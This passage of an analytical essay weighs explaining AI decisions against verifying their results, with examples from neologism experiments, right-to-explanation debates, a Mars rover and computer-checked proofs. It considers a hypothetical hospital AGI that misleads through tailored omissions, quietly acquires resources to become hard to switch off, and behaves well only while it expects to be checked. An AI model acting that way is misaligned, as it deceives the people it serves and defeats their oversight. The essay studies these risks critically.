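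Machines need words even less than people do to share knowledge. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) points out that people usually pass on unspoken skills slowly, by working together, whereas one machine can transfer such knowledge to another at the speed of software. If AGIs shared concepts this way, they could build on them for a long time before anyone tried to explain the concepts to people.

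### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid having to put concepts into words, and note that a new concept may need a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make creating new words their main proposal in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that using familiar words makes researchers more likely to find familiar things. When OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether text was positive or negative, people called it the "sentiment neuron", although the network's concept probably differs from the human one. A new word would remind researchers that they do not yet know what the network's concept is.

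Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything with the words they have, but say the description could be too long to use. For example, anyone who had to define "house" every time they mentioned one would struggle to discuss houseboats. Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They say it may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but is likely to widen once machines overtake them.

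Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words on a small language model, Gemma-3-4B. They added a word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers representing that word. In the training examples, requests using the word were followed by answers that showed a particular concept, such as being one sentence long or very flattering. Across seven such concepts, using the new word closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the examples.

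They then asked the model what its new words meant, and tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. The longer descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. Single-word synonyms did much worse. One of these was "lack", which the model suggested for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because the two models treat it as a request for brevity and people do not.

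The test therefore shows whether a description works on a machine, not whether a person would understand it. Most of the concepts were also already familiar to people. The least familiar was a word for responses to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The experiments make it plausible that people and models could share a new vocabulary, but nobody has yet used one to explain a concept that people lacked.

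New words also have drawbacks. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding that replacing one word with a new near-synonym nearly halved machine translation performance on average. The researchers also trained each word on a fixed model, so its meaning might change if the model did.

### Explanations chosen to influence the listener

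To explain things well, an AGI would have to work out what each listener knew. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends this because different scientists need different explanations. But the same ability would help a system deceive people. Yampolskiy warns that advanced AI could adapt its explanations to a person's limitations and offer highly believable lies.

Such a system could mislead people without lying. Suppose an AGI that runs the hospital's logistics seeks approval for a new supplier. It tells the finance manager about the savings and the nurses about the shorter delivery times, and tells neither that the contract will be hard to end. Both statements are true, and the manager and nurses may approve a contract they would have rejected had they known this. LIME might also give a misleading account of a classifier, but it doesn't tailor its omissions to the reader.

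Listeners' satisfaction would not protect them, because a manipulative AGI would try to give explanations that satisfied them. A better test would be whether people could identify the system's mistakes after hearing its explanations, on cases where an examiner already knew the right answer. The hospital could also keep everything the AGI told different people about the same decision and have someone compare the accounts. Neither measure would reliably catch a system that behaved differently when it recognized a test.

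### Making explainability a legal requirement for AGI

One proposal is to require by law that AGI be explainable, as an alternative to pausing AI development. The main aim is to discourage developers from building systems that think in inhuman concepts, which may be especially hard to align with human values. Such systems would probably cost more to explain, so the law would make developers less likely to build them.

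Under this proposal, more specialized AI systems that people had carefully examined would choose features of the AGI's input or internal state and test whether changing them changed its answer, so nobody would rely on the AGI's own explanation.

In a simple example, a system has to decide whether a photograph shows a bush or a tree. A list of the effects of changing each pixel would be enormous and useless. Varying what the system believes about the plant's height, trunk or species would be better, if somebody can find those beliefs inside the system. Its answer might also depend on whether someone had just asked it about Christmas trees. If developers had to document such effects, they would have a reason to reduce them, though users often want answers that take context into account.

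The hard example is the question "do you plan to take over the world?" Small changes to the wording would reveal little, because the answer probably depends on whether the system believes it would succeed. An examiner would want to change that belief and see whether the answer changed. But a system could always answer "no", whatever it intended. A system made to believe it would succeed might also try to take over, so the test would need close supervision.

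The proposal's author expected it to increase transparency modestly but endorsed it only lukewarmly. A law might nearly ban progress in AI, or it might mainly slow the riskier approaches. It would probably be either too broad or full of loopholes, and people would argue endlessly about whether an explanation was adequate. Developers might also falsely claim to have found the relevant belief. The author thought such a law would become politically possible only after an alarming event.

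Experiments that change a system's internal state have become more practical, as the swap of "Texas" for "California" in the work on attribution graphs showed. But that swap involved a simple fact with a known right answer, and a belief about taking over the world may not correspond to anything as easy to isolate.

The assumption about inhuman concepts is also open to doubt. AlphaZero's concepts are unfamiliar but harmless, while a system could plan a fraud using ordinary ones. A law that penalized unfamiliar concepts might therefore discourage useful discoveries without stopping systems with the worst aims. The law would be easier to defend if it limited what a system was allowed to do. A developer who could not explain how an AGI formed its plans might still be allowed to use it to suggest chess moves or mathematical conjectures, but not to control a hospital.

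### Open-ended questions, self-modification and aims

Developers could prepare a list of questions for a virtual doctor, but not for an AGI, whose tasks might range from ordering bandages to designing drugs. A language model can respond to any question, but people can only test its explanations on a sample. Good results on questions about loans would be weak evidence about its explanations of drug design, and the most important questions might be about tasks that no examiner had thought of.

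An AGI might also rewrite parts of itself. Saved copies of earlier versions would let an investigator rerun past decisions, but an explanation of how the system handles emergencies might be out of date within days. A law could require somebody to examine each new version before it replaced the previous one, though this would slow the system's improvement.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, focuses on superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, arguing that a solution for this worst case would also cover easier ones. But even if an explainability requirement failed in the worst case, it could still work for an AGI whose developers controlled when it changed.

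Yampolskiy also quotes Worley's definition of alignment, which requires that the AI learn people's values and that people know enough about the AI to believe it shares them. Explaining decisions one at a time does not meet the second requirement. Suppose the hospital's AGI rents more computers in March to speed up scheduling, takes over the backup system in May to prevent data loss, and asks in July for authority to approve its own purchases because staff are slow to reply. Each explanation could be accurate and sensible, but the staff would still not know whether the AGI was solving three separate problems or making itself hard to switch off.

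Full access to the system's weights might not settle the question. An examiner could run the system in any situation they could describe, but there are far too many to try them all, and the AGI's aims would matter most in situations nobody had foreseen.

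## 2019 to 2026: Whether checking results can replace explaining them

People might be able to check an AGI's results even if they could not follow its explanations. A hospital can count its infusion sets without knowing how the logistics agent ordered them, and a computer can confirm a checkmate in 12 moves that no person could work through. If checking were enough, explainability requirements would hardly need to extend to planners or AGI.

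### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A parent will demand to know why a child hit her brother but not why she started to dance, and it would be odd to conclude that children in general must be explicable. Similarly, whether an employee or a program refuses a loan, the refusal needs an explanation because it can harm someone.

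On this view, many useful systems need no explanation. One of Robbins's examples is a program that detects signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. It was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. Another program classifies photographs of moles as malignant or not. Doctors find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody requires them to, so Robbins would judge the program by its accuracy alone.

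Robbins underestimates the possible harm in both cases. He writes that the emergency-call program cannot cause harm, but acknowledges in a footnote that operators may come to rely on it and miss cases they would have caught themselves. He mentions that a positive result for a mole leads only to a biopsy, but not that a negative one can leave a cancer untreated. Still, these are reasons to test the programs thoroughly, and not obviously reasons to require explanations. For example, testing the mole program on more patients with dark skin would reveal that it does worse on them, while an explanation of a single result might not.

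For decisions that do need explaining, Robbins sees a catch in asking machine learning for the explanation:

1. The explanation must list the considerations behind the decision, so that a person can accept or overrule it.
2. The person can do this only by already knowing which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows that can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
4. Machine learning is therefore unnecessary.

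Robbins concludes that learned models should not make such decisions. But step 3 does not follow from step 2, because people can often recognize a bad reason without being able to specify how to combine good ones. The students who learned that a classifier identified wolves by the snow in the photograph could see that this was wrong, but few could have written a program to tell wolves from huskies. A loan officer may likewise know that income and debt are relevant and skin colour is not, without knowing how much weight to give income and debt. Machine learning is used to work out those weights.

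Robbins also calls hand-coded programs inherently explicable, but MYCIN's rules and the theatre scheduler are counterexamples. His main point still holds, and it answers part of the question about planners, since a decision that needs explaining still needs explaining when a different kind of software makes it.

The principle is harder to apply to agents, because people may not know in advance which of an agent's decisions will matter. For example, cancelling an order of infusion sets looks harmless until the ward runs out of them.

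### What people need in order to challenge a decision

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, agrees with Robbins that the duty to explain does not depend on the use of AI, because a bureaucracy can be as opaque as an algorithm. But Vredenburgh wants explanations for the people a system's decisions affect, while Robbins wants them mainly for the people who use the system, such as doctors.

The right to explanation protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. This ability matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.

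Vredenburgh considers the objection that evidence of unfairness, for example from audits, would be enough without explanations. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified. All the applications included personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family. If they learned only their score, they would not know what the employer thought it measured or whether it did, so they might not realize they had anything to contest.

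Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers should state their rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and offer people free expert help in using this information. She does not ask them to explain the software's inner workings. Knowing the general rules can be enough to correct individual mistakes. For example, an Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Once the public knew about this method, they could challenge their notices without learning how the program had processed their own cases.

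The proposal works less well for complex models, for which Vredenburgh accepts simplified rules that are only approximately true. Someone the bank refused because of an exception to those rules would get a false explanation. Rudin's objection applies here too, and such an explanation would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice, which requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. Vredenburgh would rule out opaque systems for some high-stakes decisions, including those that harm people who had no chance to learn how to comply.

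Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases, or for most kinds of explanation. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, would put justifiability before transparency, meaning that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct. That would suit a patient who wants to know whether a treatment is right, but it would not protect a loan applicant whom the bank refused because of race if the applicant's income also happened to be too low. The bank could correctly justify the refusal by the applicant's income without mentioning race.

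### Whether AI faces a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. For example, an applicant's clothes may sway a loan officer within seconds, and the officer may then sincerely give a different reason. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they think it should require the kind of explanation people give each other, in terms of beliefs and desires, rather than an account of the system's internal machinery.

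In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021), Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that explanations of this kind are sometimes inadequate. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after software pushed its nose down because a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this leaves out the design mistake of relying so heavily on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people design software but not brains, so they bear more responsibility for what software does.

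In other cases, an explanation in terms of beliefs may not be possible. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that detects dogs in photographs using a combination of pixel values such as *x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅. Nobody can say what the network "believes" when this number is high, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people have to explain its design instead.

The Boeing example is convincing, but it supports testing as much as explanation. Engineers can check before a plane flies that no single faulty sensor will crash it. The dog example is less convincing, because a description of the network's layers and weights would not explain why it detected a dog either.

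Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, gives a better reason for treating AI differently. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same in everyone and change slowly. Loan officers may be prejudiced without knowing it, but usually in predictable ways. AI systems differ far more from each other, change quickly, and may go wrong in ways that no person would. This argument does not depend on people being transparent, and it implies that the standard should be highest for an AGI. But it supports a demand for more assurance, and explanation is only one way to provide it.

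### Two drives on Mars

NASA relied on checking when it first let a language model plan routes for the Perseverance rover. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then set waypoints where the rover would take up new instructions. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars.

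The engineers also reviewed the routes themselves and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. In one place, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided the route more precisely there.

Knowing Claude's reasons would have added little. The engineers knew what a safe route had to achieve, had a simulator that the mission uses every day, and could finish checking before the rover moved. A bad reason for choosing the corridor would not have made it more dangerous. The engineers improved the route because they had better information about Mars, not because they understood Claude's choice.

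But a simulator can only test a route against a model of the terrain, so it could miss a hazard the model leaves out. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. Two successful drives are also too few to show how often Claude's planning would fail. And if the route bypassed a rock that a scientist wanted to study, the scientist would still want to know why. Crosscheck answers that sort of question about the rover's schedule.

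### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics suits this approach even better. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, much as a simple program can check a certificate that a planning problem has no solution. The result of this check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

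*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how this worked for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The four-page note released with it did not contain the argument, because Alpöge had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, several independently written checkers had accepted it, and two organizations that support Lean had certified both the statement and the proof. Nobody had yet written out the full argument for human readers.

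Certification was quick partly because other people had written the formal statement of the hypothesis years earlier. According to Lean's manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning and the people who wrote the libraries it uses were honest.

The match was harder to establish for a proof that OpenAI released in September 2026. It shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians intended. If the formal definition of a smooth solution were accidentally so strict that nothing could satisfy it, a proof that no smooth solution exists would pass the check but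 show nothing about the equations.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had completed this comparison. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the formal statement was faithful. A proof checker cannot determine which version of a problem is worth proving. The paper also objects that this theorem lets an outside force act on the fluid, which makes the problem easier and less interesting than the version without one.

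A committee of five outside experts examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee members (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

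These cases suggest that somebody other than the developer should write the specification, in hospitals as well, preferably before the system starts work. If the company that built the logistics agent also decides what counts as good performance, a perfect score is weak evidence that the agent works well.

Many AI-written proofs have no formal version. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes an AI reviewer that read 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area, and found nontrivial mistakes in all of them. The reviewer used no formal proof checker, so it had to follow the written arguments. This kind of checking cannot replace giving reasons, because the reviewer has to check those reasons.

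### Correctness without understanding

Mathematicians who accept a computer-checked proof may still be dissatisfied with it. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes OpenAI solving a problem in quantum information theory that Yuen's own work had left open. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, since there was reportedly a Lean version, but wrote that this "doesn't give me any understanding". Yuen wanted to know why the approach would have made sense in the first place, what else it could prove and what it revealed about the field, and an hour of questioning ChatGPT did not help much.

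Poor writing is part of the problem. Tristan Buckmaster worked with Alpöge on equations related to Navier–Stokes. In the statement announcing their results, which Quanta Magazine quotes, he called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". AI proofs do not have to be like this. Experts called the method in another OpenAI proof, about distances between points, "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

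How much people need to understand a result depends on what they want to do next. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true loses little by not understanding the proof, but may have to start again if they later want to know whether the theorem still holds when one condition changes. Similarly, a hospital can know that this month's theatre schedule is feasible without knowing what to change when a surgeon falls ill.

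Physicists have proposed a compromise. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) recommends that they check how the formal statement corresponds to the physical claim, then read enough of the key steps to understand what the proof is doing. This requires less than a complete explanation and is probably realistic for proofs that many experts care about, but no hospital could do it for every decision its agents made.

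Checking can also produce some understanding on its own. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written a long proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer who doubted the proof suggested writing it in Lean instead of looking for the mistake. This forced Fukui to state one step as a separate claim, which the manuscript turned out not to prove.

### When the answer key is wrong

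Physics calculations usually have no proof checker, so examiners compare a model's answer with a human solution. If the two differ, they normally mark the model wrong, but the mistake could be in the human solution.

A mismatch between two answers shows only that at least one of them is wrong. To find out which, a reviewer needs either a third, independent calculation or the working behind both answers. With the working, the reviewer can find the line where the two diverge and decide which is mistaken. Without the working or a third calculation, a correct answer could stay marked wrong indefinitely.

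The reviewer needs the working to justify the answer, but it does not have to be a faithful record of how the model found that answer. A derivation that the model wrote afterwards would serve just as well if every step were valid. The need for justification will grow as models outperform the people who write the answer keys.

### What checking cannot supply

Verification needs a stated specification and a checker that people have good reason to trust, and a refused loan applicant has neither. The bank can verify that its software applied the bank's rules correctly, but it never finds out whether someone it turned away would have repaid. It could test narrower properties, such as whether changing the postcode ever changes the result. But the bank chooses which properties to test, and an applicant who does not know the reasons for the refusal can hardly suggest one that it missed. An applicant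 also cannot appeal against high accuracy across thousands of applicants. Article 86 of the AI Act accordingly concerns individual decisions, however well the system performs overall.

Checking can work even when nobody knows a system's aims. A computer-checked proof is just as sound if a hostile AGI wrote it, provided that people chose the statement and the checker works. An AGI that only supplied such proofs would have much less need to explain itself. But a proof has no effect until somebody uses it, while an agent's actions affect the world directly. A hospital's AGI could take actions that each pass every check but together make it harder to switch off. A long record of good results would not rule this out, because the system might behave well only while it expected people to check its work.

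Many tasks people would give an AGI also lack an adequate specification. "Never let the ward run out of infusion sets" is easy to check, but an agent could satisfy it by ordering ten years' supply. People often discover what a specification left out by asking why a system did something they did not want.

Robbins considers the extreme case of a program that explains each brushstroke of a modern painting. He thinks the explanation would be useless for deciding whether to accept a brushstroke, because there is no agreed list of what justifies one. He does allow that explanations can reveal considerations nobody had thought of, such as a link between eye colour and a disease, which doctors could then test. Similarly, if hospital staff don't agree beforehand on what a good plan would be, hearing the reasons for a proposal to close one ward and expand another would help them decide what they want.
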